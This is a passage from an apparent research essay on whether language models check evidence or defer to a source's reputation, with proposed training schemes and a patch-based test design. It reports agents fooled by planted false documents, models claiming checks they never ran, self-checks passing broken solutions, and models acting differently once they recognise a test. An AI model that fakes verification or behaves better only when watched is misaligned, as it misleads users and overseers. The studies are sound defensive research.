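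The table compares these reviews with the analyst's influence in the thread for one model, Claude Opus 4.5. Her influence is her share of the four sources' combined effect on the estimate, averaged over different patterns of agreement, so 25% would be equal weight.

| Scenario | Flaw identified in review | Influence with method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
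| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Marketing | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

Results varied widely across the scenarios behind the 74% average. In the retention thread, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the analyst no extra influence for an impossible interval, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did nearly the same. In the marketing thread, Opus probably didn't know that the p-value was impossible. The disease thread is the strongest evidence that models fail to use what they know. Opus could identify the flaw when reviewing the claim alone, but all six models gave the analyst more influence with the impossible correlation than with the valid one.

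Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader should treat impossible statistics as no better than none. That standard may be too lenient, because an impossible interval is also evidence that the analyst made a mistake or invented her results. It should therefore leave her with less influence than her method alone would. By this stricter standard, even Opus trusted her too much in the retention thread.

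### Noticing the flaw and using the figure anyway

Five of the models showed their reasoning, so the researchers could see how often they questioned the impossible statistics. They did so in 12% to 29% of trials in the retention thread and in at most about 6% of trials in the other threads. When the models questioned the retention interval, they still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described her figure as "the most methodologically rigorous" and answered exactly 75%. In a disease trial, it suspected that the correlation of 0.97 reflected a flaw in the analysis, then cited the same number as a reason to trust the forecast.

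Endorsing a flawed analysis isn't always wrong, because an analyst can misstate an interval and still have counted her customers correctly. But a model that notices such a flaw should move at least part of the way back towards the other sources, and in that trial Opus didn't move at all.

Pradhan and Goley looked for the cause inside two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell valid statistics from impossible ones. When the model read the claim alone, a probe trained on one scenario could usually tell them apart in another scenario, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. In the full thread, the scores dropped to 0.52 and 0.56. The researchers took these readings before the model began to reason, and its reasoning shows that it occasionally worked out the problem afterwards.

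### Prompts that made models more sceptical

Asking the models to think critically about all the sources made little difference. Asking them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent lowered the pull of impossible statistics in every model, but also lowered the pull of valid ones. The most detailed prompt listed the specific kinds of checks that would expose the flaws, such as whether an interval was too narrow for the sample. The table shows the analyst's pull when all the other sources disagreed with her.

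| Model | Impossible, no added prompt | Valid, no added prompt | Impossible, checklist | Valid, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

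Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting makes models more sceptical in general instead of better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones, because every model whose trust in impossible statistics fell also trusted valid ones less. Their figures support a milder conclusion, since the checklist widened the gap between trust in valid and impossible statistics in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. But Opus's trust in valid statistics also fell by about a quarter, and Qwen's and OLMo's trust in impossible statistics rose.

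A developer couldn't rely on the checklist in practice either, because whoever writes it has to know in advance what will be wrong. The shorter instruction to verify consistency is more realistic. It produced a gap of 0.20 in Opus but changed the gap by at most 0.04 in the other five models.

### Fabricated evidence with no visible flaw

The retention interval contradicts the sample size printed beside it, but a careful forger would avoid such a contradiction. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 4,800 false claims from real news articles and had GPT-4.1 invent supporting evidence, such as expert statements and leaked reports. GPT-4.1 then reviewed its drafts and rewrote anything that conflicted with well-known facts. Other models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5.

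The first drafts of the evidence had little effect and sometimes lowered belief. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average belief rating was 1.94 with no evidence, 1.72 with the first drafts and 3.91 after three rounds of revision. Across the models tested, revised evidence raised belief ratings by an average of 93%. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for practical advice, such as whether to get vaccinated, the evidence changed 29% of its recommendations.

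Qwen-turbo was easier to fool with its reasoning mode on. Without evidence, it rated the subtlest claims at about 2 in either mode. With the revised evidence, its rating rose to 3.36 without reasoning and 4.05 with it. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models focus on whether the evidence is coherent, and the revisions had made it more coherent.

These results don't show that the models overlooked anything. Human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, and the models could not check whether a quoted official existed. A reader in that position should become somewhat more confident in the claim. How much more depends on how likely the source was to invent such evidence, and the models had no information about the source.

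One defence supplies a little of this information by having another model read the evidence first and add a warning about what its author seems to want people to believe. With GPT-4.1 writing the warnings, GPT-5's rating for the subtlest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. But the dataset contains only false claims, so these results can't show whether the warnings would have lowered belief in true ones just as much.

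### What the results imply for the three views

Yudkowsky holds that someone who knows the full argument should hardly care who made it. When the argument was identical, a specialist's label moved the newer models by only about two points, which is close to what he recommends. But he also requires that the receiver can follow the argument. If a model can't, removing the name leaves it more exposed to anyone who can write like a statistician. In the disease thread, an impossible correlation made the analyst more persuasive to every model, and hiding her name would not have helped.

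The view that the source always counts suits a model that has read the evidence but not checked it. Such a model should listen to a more accurate expert, and it can use a source's record to guard against flaws it can't see. If the marketing analyst had invented figures before, for example, a model could discount her p-value without knowing why it was impossible. But a model benefits only if it weighs each source by its reliability, and the model that trusted the session organiser and the professor equally wasn't doing that.

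Preemption makes most sense for a model that, like Raz's investor, can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 23% of its right answers and 26% of its wrong ones, so whether it changed an answer was very little help in telling if that answer was wrong. It would do best to let a more accurate adviser decide every time, provided it had identified one correctly. But if it had always adopted the specialist's answer in Tang and Lin's test, its accuracy would have fallen from 85% to 15%. In the workplace thread, it would also have had to decide whether the partner, the bank or the analyst was the authority.

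A check would often have made that choice unnecessary. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the retention claim alone, it calculated the correct interval from the sample size and found that the analyst's interval was about 50 times too narrow. In the thread, it had the same sample size and interval but questioned the interval in only 15% of trials.

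## How assistants could be trained to move from reputation to checking

Claude Opus 4.5 already knew how to test the analyst's interval. Training would have to teach it to run that test without being asked, in the middle of a conversation, and to change its estimate when the interval fails. Written as a procedure, the behaviour wanted is:

1. Estimate how far to trust the source from its record and motives, before weighing its present argument.
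2. Decide whether a check is worth its cost.
3. Run the check without regard to who made the claim.
4. Let a completed check decide whatever it covers, and combine a partial one with the source's reliability.
5. Keep a separate doubt about evidence the source may have left out.
6. Tell the user which of these steps it carried out.

In the retention thread, the assistant would start with moderate trust in the analyst, who has seen the data but may be defending her own model. An investment depends on her figure and recalculating the interval takes a second, so the assistant would do it. It would find her interval about 50 times too narrow and move its estimate back towards the other sources. Even if the interval had been right, the assistant wouldn't know whether she had dropped the customers who left in the first month. Its reply could say that it had recalculated the interval from the sample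 size but hadn't seen the customer records.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, L the loss from relying on it if it is false, and c the cost of checking it. Someone who accepts the claim unchecked has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. A near-perfect check removes almost all of that loss and costs c. Checking therefore pays when:

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a wrong answer would waste five minutes of the user's time and a check takes two. If the assistant trusts the source at 90%, the expected loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 minutes, so it should accept the claim. At 50%, the expected loss is 2.5 minutes, so it should check. The break-even level of trust is 1 − c/L, where c is the time a check takes and L is the time a wrong answer would waste. Here that is 60%. Higher stakes raise it, so if a wrong answer would waste 500 minutes, the break-even level is 99.6%,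 and the assistant should check even a claim from the number theorist it trusts at 99%.

So the assistant uses reputation to decide what to check, even where reputation is irrelevant once the check is done. With five minutes at stake, it would multiply out the stranger's factorisation but trust the number theorist's.

The rule compares checking with accepting, but the assistant can also drop the claim. If dropping a true claim loses M minutes, the expected loss from dropping this one is p × M, so a check must also take less time than that. If M is also five minutes, a two-minute check is worthwhile only when p is between 40% and 60%. For a claim with a 1% chance of being true, a two-minute check is worthwhile only if missing a true claim would lose more than 200 minutes. A mathematician who receives an amateur's proof of a famous conjecture may be in that position, since the proof is probably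 wrong but missing a correct one would be a serious loss.

An imperfect check saves less time. If it lets through a share f of false claims and never rejects a true one, the gain is (1 − p) × (1 − f) × L. For the source that shapes its false claims so that 30% of them pass, the gain is 0.5 × 0.7 × 5 = 1.75 minutes, which no longer makes up for the two minutes the check takes. The assistant should then look for a check that is harder to fool.

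A fixed threshold is also open to abuse, because the assistant never checks a source that stays above it. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) describes financial frauds in which the fraudster builds a reputation for trustworthiness and then exploits it. Random audits are a remedy. Suppose a source gains g from a lie that gets through and loses future business worth R if the assistant catches it. Lying becomes unprofitable once the audited share of claims exceeds g ÷ (g + R). If the lost business is worth nine times the gain from the lie, auditing slightly more than one claim in ten is enough. Each audit also adds a known outcome to the source's record, which makes p more accurate in later decisions.

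### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave. OpenAI released the current version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 and described it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, explains that the core of the document is a chain of command, used to determine which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Web pages and tool outputs have no authority of their own. The original 2024 rule, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required models to assume that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs contained untrusted data, and to treat any instructions inside them as information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with its predecessor and found the chain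 of command fundamentally unchanged, though OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties among the main sources of risk.

OpenAI also asks its models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An assistant that claimed to have done a check it had skipped would break that rule. The Model Spec sets a target, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

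Anthropic takes a similar approach in the January 2026 text of *Claude's Constitution*. It asks Claude to treat instructions in emails, documents and search results as information rather than orders, to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and to trust an information channel only as far as it is secure. Anthropic says the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training, but that the behaviour might not always match it.

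These rules mainly determine who may give a model instructions. They largely leave the model to decide whether to believe a document's claims, which is harder. Schlichtkrull illustrates the difference with two websites that offer airline tickets for £100. One adds that the reader should ignore cheaper competitors, which is an instruction. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days, which is a claim. A model that treats both messages as information will ignore the instruction, but it still has to decide whether the refund is real.

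### False claims as attacks

Schlichtkrull calls the second message an attack by content. Software that looks for hidden commands misses it, because a lie can be worded exactly like a true statement. He cites fake listings on online marketplaces that warn human readers away, so they catch only automated buyers.

To measure the danger, he wrote 60 scenarios. In each, an AI agent researching something for a user finds a misleading document and must decide whether to include it in a summary. Some versions added a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The table shows how often models included the document.

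| Model | No help | Refutation | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of 19 models | 89% | 39% | 15% | 5% |

The warning about the source worked better than the refutation in every model. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the refutation was only another assertion, which the models couldn't test. The scenarios also contained no honest documents, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score.

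Schlichtkrull proposes that agents defend themselves as human fact-checkers do. The agents would pick the most important claims, look for outside evidence, examine the reliability of the sources, reach a verdict and explain it to the user. False claims tend to recur, so searching earlier fact-checks is often an easy way to start.

His steps are close to the procedure above, but evidence about a charity or a health product usually comes from other web pages, whose reputations also matter. He reports that the best fact-checking systems at the time correctly verified only 60 to 65% of real-world claims. If a system judged both true and false claims correctly 65% of the time, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.9, which is far weaker evidence than a pass from casting out nines. The assistant should use such a verdict only to adjust its trust in the source.

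Fake charities were the most successful attack, fooling the models 99.5% of the time on average. Donations peak just after a disaster, before well-sourced evidence about a new charity is online. An agent could wait for that evidence, but the delay would count toward c.

### Training on right answers alone

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The program might compare a number with the known solution or run tests on code. Nobody tells the model when to trust a source, but it might learn this, since trusting the right sources and checking the others should both earn better scores.

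Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested this on two small models with mathematics and programming problems. Before answering, each model saw answers from two other AI agents and their answers to five earlier problems. During training, one agent was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers then tested what happened when the reliable agent was wrong and the unreliable one right, and when both were wrong. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5-3B in mathematics.

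| What the agents supplied | Roles as in training | Roles reversed | Both agents wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |

When the agents swapped roles, accuracy fell by only 5 to 11 points, far less than it would have if the model had relied on their records. The model had mostly learned to pick the better-looking of two answers, and had largely stopped working things out for itself. The same model trained without agents to consult scored 64.9%, well above its scores when both agents were wrong.

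The training data explain much of this. One of the two answers was always right, so the model never had to find a third. A reward for correct answers can therefore teach a model to depend on its sources if at least one of them is right on every training question. The scores are all multiples of 1/37, which suggests the test had only 37 questions, but a fall from 73.0% to 5.4% is much too large to be chance.

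### Teaching a model to judge the source first

Zhou and colleagues responded by splitting the task into two stages. In their method, Epistemic Context Learning, the model first sees only the agents' earlier answers and names the agent it judges most reliable. In the second stage, it no longer sees that history, but gets the new problem, the agents' new answers, and its own note on whom to trust. Training rewards it for naming the right agent in the first stage and for answering correctly in the second.

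Qwen 2.5-3B's score rose from 73.0% to 81.1% when it saw only the agents' answers, and from 86.5% to 100% when it also saw their reasoning. A model can reach 100% just by following the agent that was always right. The gains depended on the separation. When the researchers gave the same extra reward to a model that saw everything at once, its answers-only score fell to 62.2%, because it learned to guess the reliable agent from the new answers instead of the record.

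In a harder test, one truthful agent competed with three that argued for wrong answers. On 90 exam questions in many subjects, Qwen 3-8B scored 70.0% when it followed the two stages without training and 83.3% after training. Training did not improve the smaller Qwen 3-4B, which went from 84.4% to 82.2%, so its benefit came from the procedure itself.

The history didn't show which earlier answers were right, so the models had to judge them from their own knowledge. This is the weaker of the two ways of assessing a source that Merdes and colleagues distinguished. This approach worked on the general exam, where the two trained models named the reliable agent 97% and 87% of the time. On difficult science questions, where the models most needed good advice, they named it only 53% and 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

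Trusting a source's record is also dangerous when the source changes. Gemini 3 Flash, which used the two stages without training, got 90.0% of the science questions right on its own and 97.5% with the truthful agent's help. When the agent it had learned to trust gave a wrong answer, its score fell to 35.0%. It also scored 35.0% when all four agents were wrong, but this rose to 55.0% when the researchers had it work out its own answer separately and take that into account. The extra step did not lower its score in the ordinary test, where it got 100%.

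That result supports putting an independent check after the estimate of trust. Epistemic Context Learning trains the estimate but not the check, and it is unclear whether the skill carries over to new subjects. The method still helped when Zhou and colleagues varied the number of agents and the length of the history, but their training and test questions came from the same datasets.

### Learning from a Bayesian reasoner and from pairs of prompts

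A model can also learn from examples of good reasoning under uncertainty. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) had a program recommend flights to simulated travellers and use Bayes' rule to update its estimate of each traveller's preferences. They then trained language models to copy the program's recommendations. These models did better than models trained to copy a teacher that always knew the right flight, and their improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping.

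Training a model to copy a reasoner that is sometimes wrong can help because the reasoner's guesses depend only on the evidence so far. Training on the correct answers doesn't show the model what a reader should have concluded without them. Applied to sources, the method would teach a model to assign a 90% probability to an unchecked claim from the source with r = 0.8, including in the one case in ten where the claim is false. But judging a source is a different task from inferring what a traveller likes, and the study doesn't show that the skill transfers.

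Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in something that shouldn't affect the answer. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo, using prompts with and without a misleading hint. On new tasks, the model reasoned its way to the hinted answer 86% less often. Its susceptibility to other kinds of hint also fell, by 37% on average. Schuster and colleagues used similar pairs of prompts to make Gemma-3-4B less sensitive to repeated claims.

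The difficulty is deciding what an assistant should learn to ignore. A misleading hint never deserves weight, but a source's name deserves a lot before a claim is checked and almost none once the check is complete. Training an assistant to respond identically to prompts that differ only in the source's name would remove useful information along with the bias.

None of these studies rewarded a model for running a check. A developer could penalize each check on the same scale as the model's mistakes. A model trained to keep its total penalty low will then learn when to check without anyone teaching it the formula. A bonus for each use of a calculator, code runner or proof checker would encourage unnecessary checks, while rewarding accuracy alone, with no penalty for checking, would lead the model to check everything.

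### A proposed training scheme

The scheme proposed below combines these methods. It uses three kinds of training example, with known answers so that a program can mark them.

- **Source-swapped pairs with checkable evidence.** The same factorisation, proof or calculation appears once under a famous name and once under an unknown one. The model has the tools to check it and should reach nearly the same verdict both times.
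- **Matched pairs without checkable evidence.** The same claim appears under both names with nothing to check. Here the model should trust the better source more, by the amount its record justifies.
- **Unsound evidence from reputable sources.** A number theorist signs a false factorisation, or a central bank publishes an impossible interval. Sound evidence from unknown sources balances these examples, so that a famous name doesn't become a sign of a trap.

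Bayes' rule supplies the targets. For the sources with r = 0.8 and r = 0.1, a claim that starts at even odds and the strong check from the earlier examples, they are:

| What the model has learned | Source with r = 0.8 | Source with r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source's word only | 90% | 55% |
| Strong check passed | 99.99% | 99.92% |
| Strong check failed | 8% | 1% |

The seven-point gap after a failure is correct, because this check wrongly fails one true claim in a hundred and the better source's claim was more likely to be true to begin with. Training the model to give both sources identical verdicts would teach it a small error. The model can close the gap by running a second, independent check of the same strength. If that also fails, both probabilities drop below 0.1%.

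The model would state the probability that a claim is true before and after any check, and the trainer would penalise the squared difference between each stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Honest estimates receive the lowest average penalty. If 90% of a source's claims are true, a model that always reports 90% has an average penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for always reporting 100% and 0.25 for always reporting 50%. Separate penalties for relying on false claims, rejecting true ones and running checks would teach the model when a check is worthwhile.

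Zhou and colleagues hid the new answers from the model while it was judging its sources. The scheme would also hide the source's name while the model runs the check. Otherwise the model could learn to check a professor's proof less carefully and still report that the proof passed.

Some of the matched pairs should include evidence that looks impressive but can't be checked, such as an invented quotation from an official. If the evidence in training could always be tested, the model might learn to ignore a source's reputation whenever a claim came with evidence. A known forger could then get false claims accepted by attaching a table of made-up numbers.

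Trainers would also need to ask the model two questions about evidence that a source has selected. For the supplement company's published result, they would ask whether the calculation is right and whether the supplement works. The company's name should affect only the model's second answer.

### How the training could go wrong

If human or automated graders favour replies that include "I checked this", a model can score higher by writing those words without checking anything. A trainer can compare each such statement with the model's tool log and penalise any that have no matching entry. A matching entry doesn't prove that the check was real, because a program that just prints "verified" also leaves one. To catch this, the trainer can run the same check on an altered claim. A real multiplication accepts 83 × 97 = 8051 and rejects 83 × 97 = 8052, while the fake check accepts both. The alteration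 must be an error that the check can detect, since casting out nines is a genuine partial check but would still accept 8015, which has the same digits as 8051. Calculations that a model does without tools leave no log entry, so it should describe them as its own working and not as a test it has run.

Training on many unsound examples could make a model sceptical of everything. In Pradhan and Goley's workplace threads, prompts to verify statistics often lowered trust in valid figures too. Suppose half the textbook claims in training are false, although 90% of such claims are true in real use. Under the rule for when to check, a model that learns to expect only half of textbook claims to be true will spend two minutes checking each one, when accepting it would lose half a minute on average. That wastes an average of a minute and a half per claim, and where no check is possible the model will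 reject or hedge claims it should accept. To prevent this, the trainer should keep the share of false claims from each kind of source realistic in the examples that teach trust, and penalise the model for rejecting true claims.

The opposite failure is to ignore sources altogether. A model that does this will look perfect on source-swapped pairs, because ignoring the name is the easiest way to treat them alike. Schuster and colleagues' training against repetition had a mild form of this side effect, as it reduced their model's preference for better sources by up to 27.5%. The matched pairs discourage this, because a model that ignores names will give 72.5% to both sources when it should give 90% to one and 55% to the other.

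Even with these pairs, a model might learn to tell the two cases apart by subject, ignoring names in mathematics and using them in medicine. It would then wrongly ignore the name on a long proof that it couldn't check without a proof checker. Trainers could guard against this by sometimes taking the tools away. If the model has a code runner, it should test a stranger's program and accept it if it passes. It should consider who wrote the program only when it can neither run nor follow the code.

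## How to test whether an assistant makes the shift

A developer who has trained an assistant this way needs to find out whether its trust really moves from the source to the check. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a source's record mattered when a model had nothing to check, and Pradhan and Goley measured whether models treated valid statistics differently from impossible ones. The experiment proposed below combines both measurements and adds a tool that can settle the claim. It varies three things independently:

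- the source's reputation, which is good, poor or unstated
- the evidence, which is sound or subtly unsound
- the model's access, which is to the claim alone, to the claim with its evidence, or to both with a tool that can check them

### A code fix in all its versions

Code fixes make good test items because AI agents often report them and a computer can check them. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) describes a recheck of ten of these reports from a system of AI agents in live use. Four failed a simple check that the named code existed and that the program called it. Ten is a small sample, so the true failure rate could be from about 12% to 74%.

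For the example item, suppose an invoicing program should round half-cents up but doesn't. A contributor submits a patch and writes that it fixes the problem and passes all the project's tests. One test requires 0.375 to become 0.38, and another requires 0.125 to become 0.13. The sound patch uses a decimal routine set to round halves up. The unsound patch uses Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit. It correctly turns 0.375 into 0.38, but it turns 0.125 into 0.12 and fails the second test. A programmer reading the patch could easily miss the error, but running the tests exposes it.

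| Part of the prompt | Versions |
|---|---|
| Contributor | 36 of their last 40 patches worked; 22 of their last 40 worked; no record given |
| Patch | Decimal routine (sound); built-in rounding (unsound) |
| Access | Claim alone; claim, patch and tests; the same with a tool that runs the tests |

The tests must belong to the project, because a contributor who supplied them could write tests that the patch was bound to pass.

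The table gives 18 combinations but only 15 different prompts, because the three prompts that show the claim alone are the same whichever patch lies behind it. Running those three prompts twice is still useful because it provides a null test, which Kaplan (2026) recommends in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. A null test compares two samples of answers from the same model under the same conditions, so any difference between them is noise or a fault in the experiment.

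Testers should record both whether the model would accept the patch and the probability it gives that the patch works, because a yes-or-no answer can hide that estimate. Given the two records, a good reasoner would put the chances at about 90% and 55%. If it accepts any patch that will probably work, it will accept both, and its decisions will show no source gap.

When the model has seen only the claim, the tester should compare its stated probability with the contributor's record, not with whether the patch is actually sound. Half the patches in the experiment are unsound regardless of who submits them, so a model that sensibly trusts a good record will be wrong more often than the record implies.

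### Measuring how far a check displaces reputation

Here the source gap is the good contributor's acceptance rate minus the poor one's, and the validity gap is the rate for sound patches minus the rate for unsound ones. A screening measure compares the source gap before and after the check:

screening measure = 1 − (source gap after the check ÷ source gap on the claim alone)

Suppose a model that sees only the claim accepts 85% of patches from the good contributor and 35% from the poor one. After it runs the tests, it accepts 97% of the good contributor's sound patches and 95% of the poor one's. The source gap shrinks from 50 points to 2, so the screening measure is 1 − 2/50 = 0.96. A value of 1 would mean the check removed all of reputation's influence, and 0 would mean it removed none.

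Medical statisticians use the same formula to judge surrogate markers, which are measurements that stand in for a trial's main outcome. Knowlton and Parast (2026), in *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners*, divide the treatment effect that remains after accounting for the marker by the total effect, and subtract the result from 1. In the patch experiment, the contributor's record corresponds to the treatment and the test result to the marker. *Informed decision‐making* describes a stricter medical standard, Prentice's criterion, which requires the marker to screen off the treatment, meaning that the outcome no longer depends on the treatment once the marker is known.

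The formula is undefined when the total effect is zero, as it would be for a model like Qwen3.8-27B, whose choices didn't respond to the observers' records. Such a model doesn't rely on reputation, so a check has no reliance to remove. Knowlton and Parast warn that estimates also become unstable when the total effect is close to zero, and that they can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The model in the example would score 1.04 if it favored the poor contributor by 2 points after the check.

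According to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, the ratio has wide margins of error unless the total effect is more than about four times its standard error. With 100 trials per contributor, acceptance rates of 85% and 35% differ by about eight standard errors. For rates of 62% and 57%, it would take about 3,000 trials per contributor to reach four standard errors. If a model's initial gap is small, the tester should report the acceptance rates without the ratio.

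A tester also can't tell screening off from outweighing by a high score alone. If we treat the acceptance rates in the example as probabilities, the good contributor's odds are 10.5 times the poor one's before the check. Under pure outweighing, this ratio would stay the same after the check. With the poor contributor at 95%, the good one would be at 99.5%, and the screening measure would still be high, at 0.91. In the example the ratio falls to 1.7, so the model has stopped giving the record its full independent weight. The tester should therefore report the odds as well.

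### Patterns of results

The screening measure can mislead even when it is well estimated, because a model can score high without using the result of the check. The table shows invented acceptance rates for five kinds of model, with the good contributor's rate first in each pair.

| Model | Claim alone | Sound patch, tests available | Unsound patch, tests available | Screening measure | Validity gap |
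|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 85%, 35% | 97%, 95% | 3%, 1% | 0.96 | 94 points |
| Follower of labels | 85%, 35% | 85%, 35% | 85%, 35% | 0 | 0 |
| Model that ignores sources | 60%, 60% | 96%, 96% | 2%, 2% | Undefined | 94 |
| General sceptic | 12%, 4% | 15%, 13% | 3%, 1% | 0.75 | 12 |
| Model impressed by the look of rigour | 85%, 35% | 97%, 95% | 95%, 93% | 0.96 | 2 |

The model impressed by rigour has the same screening measure as the ideal reasoner, but it accepts nearly every broken patch that comes with code and tests. Pradhan and Goley saw this pattern when they asked models which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. Models chose the analyst 7% to 36% of the time when she gave only a number, and 76% to 100% of the time when she added a method and impossible statistics.

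The general sceptic accepts very few broken patches, but only because it rejects about 85% of the good ones. The model that ignores sources does as well as the ideal reasoner once it can run the tests. It does worse only in the claim-alone column, where it treats a contributor who is right 90% of the time like one who is right 55% of the time.

When the model has evidence but no tool, the source gap should fall between the gaps in the other two conditions. How far it shrinks depends on how often the model can spot the flaw by reading. The tester can measure this by first asking the model to review each patch with no contributor named. The tester can use the prompts with no stated record to tell whether a source gap comes from extra trust in the good contributor or extra distrust of the poor one.

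The tester should measure both the source gap and how many broken patches the model accepts from each contributor, because the gap alone doesn't show how much harm a label does. In Tang and Lin's main experiment, the specialist label increased the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B changed their answers by similar amounts (5.2 and 5.0 points). It lowered Llama's accuracy by 3.8 points but had no detectable effect on Mistral's.

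### Changing the label and nothing else

Small differences between prompts can be mistaken for an effect of reputation. Tang and Lin at first added filler sentences to make their prompts similar in length, but the amount of filler then varied with the source, so their cleanest test omits the filler. The prompts in *Labels, Sources and Routes* matched once the line naming the source was removed. A program can remove that line from the patch prompts and reject any pair that still differs.

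The claim should also sound equally confident under every label. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) lists a series of notes in which a weak source suggests that the answer "might be" X and a strong one states that it "is" X. A model that follows the strong note more often could be responding to its confident wording rather than to its source. The paper also includes a better format, in which one sentence describes the speaker and the next quotes the claim in the same words for every speaker. But it describes the expert as "verified", which could suggest that someone has checked the answer. Describing the expert by a track record, such as 36 working patches out of 40, avoids this.

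The test items should cover subjects and kinds of flaw that the model didn't meet in training, because it may have learned to ignore names only in some subjects. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, for example, cover 25 domains, and none of them overlaps with the material used to develop the benchmark. Each new subject needs some claims that the model can check and some that it can't.

Kaplan's results are a reason to run every test with step-by-step reasoning both on and off. He trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers with reasoning on looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. He measured traits such as self-interest, but an assistant might similarly disregard a contributor's name when it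 reasons and rely on it when a user turns reasoning off to save time.

### Whether the model ran the check

An assistant can have a tool without using it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten AI agents working on command-line tasks. For each attempt, the researchers found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state on a fresh system and ran the official tests. They could then compare the true result with the agent's own check.

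The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time. Their checks passed about 90% of correct solutions but also passed nearly 39% of incorrect ones, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3. That is weaker evidence than even the weak check in the earlier examples provided. Only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct, partly because many of the first solutions were wrong. A log entry therefore shows that the model ran something, but not that it completed a good check.

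The patch experiment avoids this problem by supplying the tests. The log still has to show that the model ran them on the submitted patch, that they finished, and what they returned. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) has a suitable format, in which the model records the check it ran and what it observed, or reports "unverified" if it couldn't run the check.

The tester's own software can also fail. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a program called every test without the inputs that some of them needed. Those tests failed on everything, including a correct reference solution, and made up 282 of the 323 tests the researchers had counted as invalid. Running every test on one patch known to work and one known to be broken would reveal such a fault before the experiment starts.

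The tester should run the tool condition in two forms. In the first, the model must run the tests, and the tester calculates the screening measure from these trials. In the second, the model may choose whether to run them, which shows whether it checks when a check is worth the cost. The tester should not calculate the screening measure only from trials in which the model chose to run the tests, because a model that follows the cost rule will check the poor contributor more often than the good one. It may also save its checks for patches that look suspicious, so the checked patches from the two contributors would no longer be comparable.

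### Models that recognise a test

A prompt that sets out a contributor's record next to a subtly broken patch looks like a test. A model that recognises it as a test may check the patch more carefully than it would in ordinary work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the one from a test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

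Looking for remarks about being tested isn't enough, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it. The remarks also need careful scoring, especially if the experiment has the model run software tests, because the model may be referring to those. Under a rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026), hedged comments such as "this might be a test" count as awareness of being tested, but not every use of the word "test" does.

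The tester can ask the model in a separate request whether each transcript seems to come from an evaluation, then compare the source gaps on the most and least test-like items. When Kaplan made a similar comparison, the most test-like questions gave much the same results as the rest, though he doesn't rule out an effect. If the gaps differ, the less test-like items are the better guide to ordinary use. The tester can create more of these items by placing the patch in the middle of a long, routine programming session.

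### How many trials the experiment needs

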